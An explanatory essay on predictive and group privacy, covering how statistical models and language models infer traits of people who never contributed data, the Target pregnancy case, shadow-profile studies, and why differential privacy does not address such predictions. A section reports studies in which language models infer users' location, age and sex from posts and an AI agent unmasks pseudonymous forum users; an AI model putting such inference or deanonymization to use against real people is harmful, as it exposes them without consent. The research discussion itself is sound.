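# Group privacy and predictive privacy: whether privacy protection should cover predictions about people who were never in a dataset

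## What does it mean to predict something about someone who was never in the data?

Most privacy rules cover the records that a hospital, shop or government office holds about a person. They govern who may collect those facts, who may see them and when the holder must delete them. These rules are a poor fit for predictions made with statistical models. An organisation can use the records of several thousand people to find which visible habits are associated with an illness, a pregnancy or a political opinion, then predict these things about someone who never gave it a record.

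Group privacy means privacy that a group as a whole holds or is owed. In *Predictive privacy*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021) introduced that newer term for a person's protection against anyone who uses many other people's data to predict personal information about her without her knowledge or against her will. Such predictions are already routine. Mühlhoff's examples include targeted advertising, insurance pricing, short-listing job applicants, setting credit terms, and scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the person a prediction is about has grounds for complaint. A small made-up case makes it easier to see what they disagree about.

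### Alice and the 10,000 volunteers

Suppose 10,000 volunteers give a research team their medical and shopping records, and 500 of them (5%) have a certain medical condition. The team finds a shopping pattern, a particular mix of products, in the records of 400 of the 500 people with the condition and 475 of the 9,500 people without it.

| Volunteers | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
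|---|---|---|---|
| Show the pattern | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Do not show it | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Alice did not volunteer. She does shop, though, and a retailer that has bought the team's finding sees the pattern in her purchases. Before looking at her basket, the retailer could say only that she had the same 5% chance as anyone else. Now it can compare her with the 875 volunteers who show the pattern. Of those, 400 have the condition, so her estimated chance is 400/875, or about 46%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer from the percentages alone:

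(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 0.46

The estimate has risen ninefold, but Alice is still more likely than not to be free of the condition, because 475 of the 875 people with the pattern (54%) do not have it. The pattern is sixteen times as common among volunteers with the condition as among those without it, but healthy volunteers outnumber ill ones nineteen to one, so more of the people with the pattern are healthy than ill. The same data also give a prediction for a shopper without the pattern, whose chance of having the condition falls to 100/9,125, about 1%.

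All of this assumes that Alice resembles the volunteers. Mühlhoff notes that generalising from a sample to a wider population requires a representative sample, and a large sample is not necessarily representative. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, describes how the American magazine *The Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million postal replies before the 1936 presidential election and forecast that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 55% to 41%. Roosevelt won by 61% to 37%. The magazine had found its respondents through car registrations and telephone directories, which at that time over-represented wealthy people. Volunteers for a medical study may likewise have joined because they were worried about their health. If only 1% of ordinary shoppers have the condition, the same pattern puts Alice's chance at about 14%, so a retailer that still uses 46% greatly overestimates it.

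In the example, the volunteers are contributors, or members, because their records are in the dataset the team used to make the statistic. Alice is a non-member. The retailer holds the model and decides what to do with it. Alice's purchases are the auxiliary data, the easily obtained facts that go into the model. The condition is the target trait, the fact that the retailer wants and does not have. Mühlhoff writes this as a function, P_W: D_i ↦ A_i, where W is the stock of records about many people, D_i is what the holder knows about person i, and A_i is the resulting guess about that person.

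The notation is useful because it separates what came from the volunteers (W), what came from Alice's shopping (D), and what the retailer made (A). The retailer no longer needs W once the team has calculated the four numbers in the middle of the table, which contain no names, so deleting all 10,000 records would not change Alice's 46%.

An inference is any conclusion about a person drawn from other facts. A prediction is an inference that remains uncertain, and it can be about the present, such as whether Alice has the condition today. The retailer crosses what Mühlhoff calls the prediction gap when it goes from estimating that 46% of people with Alice's basket have the condition to treating Alice herself as ill.

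Medicine now has a real example on a much larger scale. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the health histories of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The model estimates a person's future rates of more than 1,000 diseases from their past diagnoses and, where the records have them, facts such as sex, weight and smoking. The researchers then ran it, with no change to its parameters, on registry records of 1.93 million Danes, whose records had not been used to train it. This was a scientific test, but an insurer with the same parameters and the same kind of records could do the same calculation.

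### Where the facts about Alice come from

The retailer needs data about Alice to feed into the model, and much of the moral and legal argument depends on who supplied it. In the example so far, Alice did. She bought the products herself and may well know that shops keep receipts, but she cannot see what someone who holds the table can infer from them. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020), a survey of the ways one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose, calls this a similarity-based dependency, in which an observer infers Alice's unknown trait from her similarity to people whose trait is known.

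Alice's friends and relatives can also supply the facts for a prediction about her, without her doing anything. Barocas and Levy call this a tie-based dependency, and genetics is the clearest example. An altered copy of the gene BRCA2 greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a person who carries one altered copy has a one-half chance of passing it to each child. A positive test on Alice's mother can therefore raise Alice's own chance of carrying it to about 50%, slightly higher than the shopping pattern raised her chance of having the other condition.

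This has happened across the whole of Iceland. Zimmer (2015) reported in *The New York Times* that the genetics company Decode had sequenced the complete DNA of some 10,000 Icelanders and held partial data on another 150,000. By filling in the gaps statistically, the company could identify every Icelander with the BRCA2 mutation, including people who had never taken a genetic test. Decode did not tell the carriers, and its founder, Kari Stefansson, wanted the government to change the policy that prevented this. "It's a crime not to approach these people," he said. His complaint gives reason to doubt that people outside a dataset would always rather nobody made predictions about them, since some of the women identified could have had earlier screening.

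Smartphone data can produce a looser version of this kind of prediction. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), a system named PRIVA-SEE generated inferences about the study's participants, some of which concerned people close to them. One suggested that the participant "or someone close to you" had experienced trauma or stress related to memory loss. A guess that vague can hardly expose a particular relative. But 2.3% of the inferences named a specific user, friend or family member, and the friends and family had not joined the study.

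A third source is group membership alone. Suppose the retailer has no receipts for Alice and knows only her postcode. If 600 of the volunteers live there and 60 of them have the condition, the retailer's estimate of the chance that Alice has it rises from 5% to 10%, as does its estimate for each of her neighbours. This prediction is much weaker than the one from her basket, but harder to avoid, since she would have to move house. *The CCPA, “Inferences Drawn,” and Federal Preemption* (Jordan Blanke, 2022) cites similar research that used location information from public Twitter posts to infer average income, housing costs, debt and political views from a neighbourhood.

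Now suppose instead that Alice did volunteer, and that the research team promised to keep her record secret. Several things can go wrong that resemble the predictions above and differ from them in kind. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, sort them by what the attacker is after:

- Re-identification means tracing a record without a name back to its owner, for instance by matching it with a public voter roll.
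- Reconstruction means working out the secret facts in the records from published statistics.
- Tracing means finding out whether a given person is in the dataset at all, which matters if the dataset consists of, say, patients of an abortion clinic.

An attacker can sometimes reconstruct a person's data by simple subtraction. If the team publishes that 500 volunteers have the condition, and that 499 have it when the volunteer with Alice's postcode and date of birth is left out, anyone can work out that Alice has it. Dwork and colleagues describe a general form of the attack, in which an attacker uses roughly n answers about a dataset of n people to recover the secret fact for almost everyone in it, provided that the errors in those answers are well below 1/√n. For 10,000 volunteers, 1/√n is one percentage point.

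The subtraction needs only Alice's record, and would work even if the condition struck people at random. The retailer's prediction about an Alice who stayed at home does not need her record, but it does need a real connection between shopping and the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore discuss this kind of correlation under the heading "The Attack that Isn't". They observe that learning that smoking causes cancer may reveal something about a known smoker, but that researchers would have learned it whether or not that smoker took part. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record was used, protects against re-identification, reconstruction and tracing, but it does not prevent the retailer's 46% prediction. Hardly anyone denies that exposing a volunteer's record breaches her privacy, but people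 disagree about whether it is also a breach to predict something about an Alice who never volunteered, using facts from her own purchases, her relatives or her address.

### The Target story

Writers on this subject nearly always cite Target, the American department store chain. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), an article in *The New York Times Magazine*, describes how the company's marketing staff asked Andrew Pole, a Target statistician, whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. Pole began with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had disclosed their due dates, and studied how their shopping changed as the date approached. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and more calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. He used purchases of about 25 products to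 calculate a pregnancy score and estimate a due date. He then scored every regular female shopper in the national database, which produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

This part of the story has good support. Duhigg interviewed Pole, who had already described the project at a trade conference in 2010. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reproduces a book passage in which Eric Siegel, who ran the conference and had invited Pole, recounts the talk. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to name any. In the terms of the Alice example, the women on the registry were the contributors and the other shoppers were the people predicted. The fit is imperfect because an analyst also needs data on ordinary shoppers to learn which purchases are unusual. Some of the women Pole scored may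 therefore have been in his data as part of the comparison, but none of them had told Target about a pregnancy, which was what he wanted to predict.

In the best-known part of the story, according to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target store near Minneapolis about a year after Pole built the model, angry that his daughter, still in high school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. A few days later he apologised to the manager, because she was in fact pregnant. Duhigg's source was one unnamed employee, and he names neither the father nor the daughter. He also does not show that Pole's model had anything to do with the mailing, and Siegel calls that link unsubstantiated. Piatetsky suggests that the store may have put the girl in the wrong marketing segment, and Harford suggests that everyone on the mailing list may have received such offers. Piatetsky also argues that no father would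 have noticed the baby offers, because Target hid them among unrelated ones. That argument is weaker, since Duhigg reports that Target began hiding the offers only after some women had reacted badly, and he does not say when.

Harford's larger objection concerns the women whose cases went unreported. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who had built similar systems for retailers, told him that there was "a huge false positive issue", meaning that many women who got the coupons would not have been pregnant. Fung thinks this is the real reason Target mixed lawn mowers in with the diapers. These false positives correspond to the 54% in the Alice example, but no one outside Target knows the company's figure. The only percentage in Duhigg's account is an 87% chance of pregnancy for a shopper whom an employee invented as an illustration.

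Scholars have added to the story in retelling it. Blanke writes that Target sent a 16-year-old a letter of congratulation. Duhigg gives no age and mentions no letter, and the congratulations appear in his article only as Pole's example of a message that would make customers uncomfortable. Mühlhoff writes that the models could recognise a pregnancy before the customers themselves knew of it, which Duhigg does not report either. The case is good evidence that a large company built a model from some women's disclosures and used it on others, but poor evidence of how often the model was right.

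### What is in dispute

If the retailer sends Alice a leaflet about the condition, or quietly raises the price of something it sells her, has it wronged her? It took no record from her and reasoned about her much as an observant shopkeeper might. If it has wronged her, is the wrong an invasion of privacy, or is it unfair treatment, discrimination or manipulation, which other laws already cover? The right to object might belong to Alice alone, or to everyone who shows the pattern, an ad hoc group that an analyst has put together and whose members don't know they belong to it. It might also belong to the people in her postcode, or to the volunteers, who gave their records to medical research and find that a shop is using those records to make guesses about strangers.

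## How well can people be predicted from other people's data?

The dispute would matter less if these predictions were mostly inaccurate. To test them, researchers usually take people whose traits they already know, fit a model to data from some of them, and compare its predictions about the others with their actual traits. These other people stand in for Alice, because the model was fitted without their data.

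### Facebook likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested this kind of prediction on 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook application called myPersonality. They predicted each volunteer's traits from their Likes, the clicks that endorse a band, a product or a page. The researchers made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They reduced each row to at most 100 numbers with singular-value decomposition, a standard compression method, and fitted a regression that predicts a trait from those numbers. In each of ten rounds, they fitted the regression to nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth.

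For traits with two values, a score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.95 at telling African American from white volunteers, 0.93 for women and men, 0.88 for gay and straight men, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, and 0.75 for lesbian and straight women. It scored between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status, smoking, drinking and drug use. Its lowest score was 0.60, for whether a volunteer's parents had separated before the volunteer turned 21.

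The predictions rarely depended on Likes that explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the volunteers whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an openly gay page, so the model relied on popular Likes that each gave a little information, such as Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of a high intelligence score, and few people would think to hide that.

Traits that vary by degree were harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, but 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Later work is in the same range. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.43 for the incomes of 2,623 Americans, so the predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in income. For personality, *Applying explainable artificial intelligence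 methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two meta-analyses that found correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

### How a high score can go with mostly wrong labels

Kosinski and colleagues describe their model's area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88 as meaning that it correctly tells gay from straight men in 88% of cases, where each "case" is a pair of men. Given a randomly chosen gay man and a randomly chosen straight man, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. In practice, a retailer or an employer would use such a model on people one at a time, from a population in which one kind of person may be far more common than the other, but the AUC is the same however common each kind is.

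The shopping pattern shows how much this matters. Suppose it is exactly as good as before, appearing in the baskets of 80% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it, but only 0.5% of shoppers have the condition instead of 5%. Among 100,000 shoppers, the numbers would then be:

| Shoppers | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the pattern | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
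| Do not show it | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

If Alice shows the pattern, her chance of having the condition is 400/5,375, or about 7%, so the retailer would be wrong about 93% of the people it flagged. Yet the pattern's AUC is 0.875, almost the same as for distinguishing gay from straight men on Facebook, and it was also 0.875 when the condition was ten times as common. Accuracy is no better a guide, because the retailer classifies 94.9% of shoppers correctly but would get 99.5% right by assuming that nobody has the condition.

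The researchers counted 4.3% of the men in the Facebook sample as gay. In this sample, a flag with the retailer's error rates would be right about only 42% of the men it flagged. The problem mostly disappears for sex or political party, because both groups are large.

A 7% chance can still be worth something to a company. It is fifteen times the chance for shoppers in general, and a firm that posts leaflets loses little on the 93% of recipients without the trait. If a model gives graded scores, its owner can also flag only the people with the highest scores. The owner will then be right more often but will miss most of the people with the trait.

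Outsiders rarely learn which choice a company has made. The Markup's *From heavy purchasers of pregnancy tests to the depression prone* (2023) described about 650,000 labels available to advertisers through Xandr, an advertising technology company. One consumer with such a label said it had his income wrong. This is only an anecdote, but outsiders have little way to find out how many other labels are wrong.

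### People who had not joined the network

Likes come from the person being predicted. It would be harder for a social network to predict things about people who have never signed up, using what its members disclose and the contact lists on their phones. Critics of Facebook call a file on such a person a shadow profile. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) found that members' email contacts were enough to infer a substantial share of the friendships between nonmembers.

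Predictions about outsiders are hard to check because researchers usually don't know the truth about them. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, avoided this problem by using 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook and whose public pages the Internet Archive had saved. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could choose a point in that order and treat everyone who joined later as a non-member. They predicted each later user's sex and sexual orientation from friends who had already joined, then checked the predictions against the profile that person eventually wrote.

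The predictions beat chance and improved as the network grew, but they were not very accurate. In one run, 60% of users were members and 90% of those shared their contacts. The model correctly sorted 52% of the non-members who had at least one member friend into six classes, such as "heterosexual woman" or "bisexual man". Heterosexual men made up 47% of the profiles that stated an interest in dating, so guessing that class every time would have done nearly as well. Gay men with a larger share of gay friends were easier to classify.

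A companion test by the same researchers shows what happens when a model flags few people. They took Friendster members who had stated whom they wanted to date, hid the answers of a random share, and had the model predict those answers from the other members' data. Lesbians were about 2% of the sample. When the model labelled someone a lesbian, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it found only 2% to 4% of the lesbians.

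Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to the Friendster archive and added relationship status. He found that network size and members' readiness to share contact lists multiply each other's effect on outsiders' privacy, so each new member who uploads an address book exposes outsiders more when the network is already large. Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* reports his caveat that he showed platforms could build shadow profiles, not that they do.

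Location was easier to predict. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) took a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and guessed each one's city from friends who had joined earlier and had probably shared their contacts. The guess was simply the most common city among those friends. The median error was 69 km, compared with 6,309 km for a guess based on random users, and the city was exactly right 32% of the time.

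The researchers could check their predictions because all these "non-members" eventually joined. People who never join may have different or fewer friends, so the results may not apply to them.

The most quoted number in this literature comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, who found that friends' posts alone give 95% of the achievable accuracy in predicting a person's next word. They collected 30.9 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. They measured how repetitive the text was and calculated from that how often the best possible predictor could guess a user's next word, without building a predictor themselves. Given a user's own earlier posts, the remaining uncertainty was typically about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 97 equally likely words from a vocabulary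 of about 5,000. Extrapolating to a large number of friends, they put the ceiling at 64% of words if the predictor has the posts of both the user and her friends, and at 61%, about 95% as high, if it has only the friends' posts.

The figure is for guessing someone's next word, which is very different from guessing her illness or her vote. Much of it also comes from the regularities of English and from everybody discussing the same news. When the researchers replaced the friends with random strangers, the ceiling was still 51%, which by the same arithmetic is 80% of what is achievable. Friends add about ten percentage points, far less than one would think from the headline figure. The researchers also chose the friends by looking at whom each user mentioned, so the calculation used some of the user's own data.

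### Language models reading ordinary posts

Most of the studies so far needed a set of people for whom the trait being predicted had already been recorded. With a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text, an observer can skip that step, paste in a stranger's posts and ask for the author's age or city. The contributors here are, in effect, everyone whose writing was used to train the model.

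In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred that a commenter was in Melbourne because they mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The main experiment tested how well nine models could infer eight traits from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income, though the income figure rests on only 40 cases. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers. Accuracy for location was still about 55% after software removed every explicit mention of a place.

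The 85.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. They read the profiles themselves, labeled the traits they could infer, and dropped the labels they were unsure of. That left 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight traits and 520 people. So GPT-4 nearly matched careful human readers on the traits they could infer confidently. The experiment can't show how well it would do on the other three quarters, or whether the readers' labels were true.

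Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, filled part of this gap with 208 Reddit users who had declared their own age and sex in the tags beside their usernames, so the labels no longer depended on what a reader could infer. They removed comments that disclosed either fact directly, then applied Staab's method with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It was right 92.1% of the time on the two traits together, though the marking was somewhat generous because a predicted age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

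Occupation is harder to predict. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), the best of four language models correctly predicted a user's broad occupational category 78% of the time and a finer category 62% of the time. The weakest was correct 36% and 3% of the time.

In *Social-HUMINT* (2026), 14 participants rated 252 inferences that a system had drawn from their own social media, and gave all but 13 of them at least 4 out of 5. Two participants gave 11 of the 13 low ratings, which the paper attributes to gaps in their self-perception. That is possible, but the two may instead have known themselves better than the system did, and 14 people are too few to settle the question.

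### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

Guesses about the person behind a pseudonymous account do little harm until somebody attaches a name to the account. Attaching a name is re-identification rather than prediction, but predictions can help, because inferred traits give a searcher a good description of the person. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested re-identification on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles had linked to their real identities on LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave what remained to an AI agent with web access. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no usable answer for the rest. These users were probably not trying very hard to hide, and the researchers say that their profiles are much easier to identify than most. In a more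 realistic test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent identified nine, as far as the researchers could verify.

Rare conditions raise the same difficulty here as they did for the retailer. Most pseudonymous accounts may have no match in whatever collection of names an attacker holds, and each of those accounts could produce a false alarm. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches and be right 90% of the time when it named one. That would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million among accounts without a match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. A single false alarm among the 5,000 would have lowered the estimated share of correct answers from 90% to about 4%. The experiment is good evidence that the system can abstain when it has little to go on, but weak evidence of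 how it would perform when matches are that rare.

### Where prediction does badly

Predictions of what will happen to someone have been much less accurate than predictions of present facts such as sex, age and home city, which show up constantly in what people do and write. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used an American study that had followed several thousand children and their families from birth. The organisers released thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for some of the families and held back the outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, a parent had lost a job or a parent had entered job training.

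According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 160 teams entered, using methods that ranged from theory-based models to models that started with very many variables. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in hardship and grades and about 5% in the other outcomes, barely better than a simple model with four predictors. Part of the difficulty is again that some outcomes are rare. Only 6% of the families whose outcomes the teams could see had faced eviction, compared with 21% that had faced a layoff, and this difference in rates also makes the scores hard to compare between outcomes.

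Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They separate the error that comes from having too few cases to learn from, which more data can reduce, from the error that remains because the data never included whatever decided the outcome. A bigger model cannot reduce the second kind. They expect life outcomes to stay hard to predict in many settings, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

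Some evidence points the other way. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study, used essays that people born in Britain in 1958 had written as children. Predictions from the essays were nearly as accurate as those from genetic data or expert assessment, or more accurate. The researchers warn that one cohort from 1958 may not resemble today's pupils. The result also fits the general pattern fairly well. An essay is a direct sample of the ability being predicted, and that ability is closely related to how far a child goes in school, whereas a childhood essay gives no such direct evidence about an outcome like eviction.

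### What the predictor still needs to know about Alice

A model can therefore predict a non-member's sex, age, ethnicity, rough location and political side well if it has some data on her own behaviour. With the same data it predicts personality, income and occupation only moderately well, and it predicts later events in her life little better than a few basic facts about her family would allow. Accuracy for illness falls somewhere in between and depends on the input. Delphi-2M predicts disease from earlier diagnoses, so anyone using it on Alice must already have her medical history, whereas the retailer needs only her receipts.

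A prediction can require only a small amount of data about a person's behaviour. Kosinski and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen Like gave better predictions than guessing, and that each further Like added less than the one before. Khan and colleagues traced GPT-4o's conclusions about real Reddit users back to their sources and found that the typical conclusion cited about 3% of the person's posts. Those posts alone were enough to recover the person's age or sex 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. Alice could delete such posts, but she would first have to know which ones they were.

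If Alice posts nothing and likes nothing, predictions about her have to rely on other people's data, and they become much less accurate. Friends' contact lists predicted where someone lived fairly well, but her sexual orientation only weakly. Relatives' genes can reveal much more, though only about inherited traits, and published census data can support guesses about race. With no facts about Alice at all, no model can do better than the population average. Few people are in that position. In the Twitter study, more than 78% of the accounts had used the phone app through which the researchers assumed Twitter collected contact lists, so someone who had never opened an account was probably in several of those lists.

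## Why does differential privacy ignore predictions about people outside the dataset?

One way to protect Alice would be to let researchers publish only statistics that teach nobody anything new about any individual. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius defined disclosure in roughly this way. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) quotes his definition, under which a disclosure happens when a release lets someone determine a fact about a person "more accurately than is possible without access" to it. The person need not be in the dataset. By this definition the volunteers' study discloses something about Alice, because it raises the estimate of her chance of having the condition from 5% to 46%.

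Dalenius thought that avoiding disclosure altogether was "not operationally feasible". Later writers often credit him with a stricter demand, that access to a database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) quotes this demand as his own words, but it is a paraphrase that appears in Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), which proves that no useful release can meet it.

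### The impossibility proof

Dwork and Naor begin with an example in which people regard their exact height as private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little about her height from this alone, but if he looks up the average and finds that it is 5 feet 6 inches, he can work out that Gross is 5 feet 4. He can do this even if she is not Lithuanian and her height is not in the database.

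It is an odd hint for anyone to have. The proof shows that a hint of this kind exists for any useful release, by constructing one:

1. If a release is useful, it answers some questions whose answers a reader could not have predicted. Write those answers as a string of zeros and ones, w.
2. Somewhere in the data there is a private fact that the release does not give away by itself. Write it as a shorter string, y.
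3. Someone who knows the data boils w down to a string r, as long as y, that looks random to anyone who has not seen the release.
4. He then combines y and r into a hint, writing 1 wherever the two strings differ and 0 wherever they agree, and gives the hint to the attacker along with the recipe for getting r from w.
5. The attacker reads w in the release, works out r and reverses the combination to get y.

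Suppose y is 0110 and r is 1011, so the hint is 1101. Someone with only the hint cannot narrow down y, because each of the 16 possible values of y fits the hint with exactly one value of r. Someone who also has the release knows that r is 1011, and comparing it with 1101 gives 0110. Cryptographers call r a one-time pad. In the parable, the average height serves as the pad.

Step 3 works only if w is hard enough to guess. Dwork and Naor measure this by the probability of the single most likely value of w, and require that probability to be below about 2^−3ℓ for a secret of ℓ bits. They then compare an attacker who has the hint and the release with one who has only the hint. The difference between their chances of success is at least

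1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ),

where γ is the chance that the data contain no secret of that length, μ is the chance of finding a secret from the release without a hint, and η measures how far r is from perfectly random. All four terms are small in the cases that matter, so the release makes almost the whole difference.

Adding noise to the statistics does not prevent this attack. An attacker who sees a slightly wrong version of w might compute the wrong r, but the person making the hint can include an error-correcting string that lets anyone with a nearly right w recover the same r. The attack fails only if the noise is heavy enough to make the release useless. Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the reader of a published statistic may be the attacker.

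Dwork and Naor's proof rules out a promise that would hold whatever the attacker already knows. It does not show that such hints are common, and they call their attacker "arguably contrived". But a hint can also be ordinary information that nobody had to construct, like Alice's shopping basket, which reveals almost nothing about her health until someone combines it with the volunteers' table.

### The definition

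A promise about everything an observer might learn is out of reach, so Cynthia Dwork and Frank McSherry proposed a narrower one in 2006, about what one person's record adds. A randomised procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

The publisher chooses the privacy parameter ε (epsilon). If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or changing one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The same limit applies to the probability of anything someone does because of the result. *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2017), gives the example of a man who thinks an insurer has a 5% chance of refusing him if his data stay out of a medical database. With ε at 0.01, adding his data can raise that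 chance to at most 5.05%.

The formula doesn't define what it means for two datasets to differ in one record. Dwork and Naor let one dataset contain a record that the other lacks. In *Coupled-Worlds Privacy*, Bassily, Groce and colleagues use datasets of equal size in which one person's record replaces another's. Replacing a record means removing one and adding another, so a procedure that meets the add-or-remove version at ε meets the replacement version at 2ε. The Alice calculations below use replacement.

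An exact count cannot satisfy either version. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman who answers a census. The count of 52-year-old women is 523 with her record, and 522 if the census office replaces it with a 60-year-old man's before counting. Anyone who knows about the other 522 can work out her age from the exact total. If the office adds random noise, it may publish 523 in either case, and the definition limits how much more likely 523 can be with her real record than with the replacement.

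The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The research team's table has four counts, and replacing one volunteer can change two of them by one each. At ε = 0.1, the team would add noise with an average size of 20 people to each count. Noise of that size on the 400 and the 475 typically shifts the 46% by two or three percentage points, so the retailer can still make nearly the same prediction about Alice. The same noise defeats the subtraction attack on a volunteer because it hides a difference of one person.

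Setting ε to zero would remove even this small influence. The result would then be equally likely with or without any one volunteer's data. Removing the volunteers one at a time would therefore never change its probability, so the result would depend on nobody's data. Nissim and colleagues suggest values of ε between about 1/1000 and 1.

### Two comparisons for Alice

| What an observer has | Estimated chance that Alice has the condition |
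|---|---|
| Her basket, but no study | 5% |
| Her basket and a study she did not join | 46% |
| Her basket and a study she joined, with ε = 0.1 | Between 43% and 48% |

Dalenius's definition compares the 5% with the 46%, and the study fails it badly. Differential privacy compares the 46% with the range in the last row. Both of those already include the rise from 5%, so the rise doesn't affect the comparison.

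No single volunteer is responsible for the rise. If one more person with both the pattern and the condition joined, the estimate would go from 400/875 to 401/876, an increase of 0.06 percentage points. Replacing a volunteer who has the pattern but not the condition with one who has both would increase the estimate by 0.11 points.

If Alice takes part herself, the observer might learn something specific to her. His starting estimate of 46% corresponds to odds of 400 to 475, or 0.842. Under the replacement version with ε = 0.1, the release can multiply those odds by at most e^0.1, to 0.931, which would raise his estimate to 48.2%. It can lower his estimate to no less than 43.2%. With ε = 1, the upper limit would be about 70%.

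This calculation assumes that the observer already knows everyone else's record, so he can learn something new only about Alice from the release. It also assumes that, given the rates in the population, Alice's record is independent of the others. If it isn't, 46% might be the wrong starting estimate, because the observer could learn more about her from her mother's record, for example, than from the general rates.

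Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, explain this choice with a medical analogy. Comparing a patient's chance of dying before and after a treatment mixes the treatment's effect with everything else that changed. A clinical trial instead compares patients who got the medicine with similar patients who got a placebo. In differential privacy, the "treatment" is the use of Alice's record. What the study teaches about people in general can be learned with or without her record, so it doesn't count as an effect of using it.

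There are also principled reasons for not counting the rise to 46%. Kifer and colleagues point out that before-and-after comparisons can show large changes even for people whose data was not used, so such comparisons would count the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a breach. Bassily and colleagues think it odd to say that something violated a person's privacy if it would have happened whether or not she took part. Nissim and colleagues add that nobody can expect more protection than they would get by staying out of a study, because a person cannot stop others from joining.

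That last argument explains why a research team cannot offer a volunteer more, but it doesn't show that Alice, who stayed out, has no complaint. Kifer and colleagues distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about herself, from confidentiality, an organisation's ability to keep what it has collected from getting out. By these definitions, differential privacy concerns confidentiality, despite its name. Alice gave the team nothing, so it has nothing of hers to leak, and the definition is satisfied however much the team's results reveal about her.

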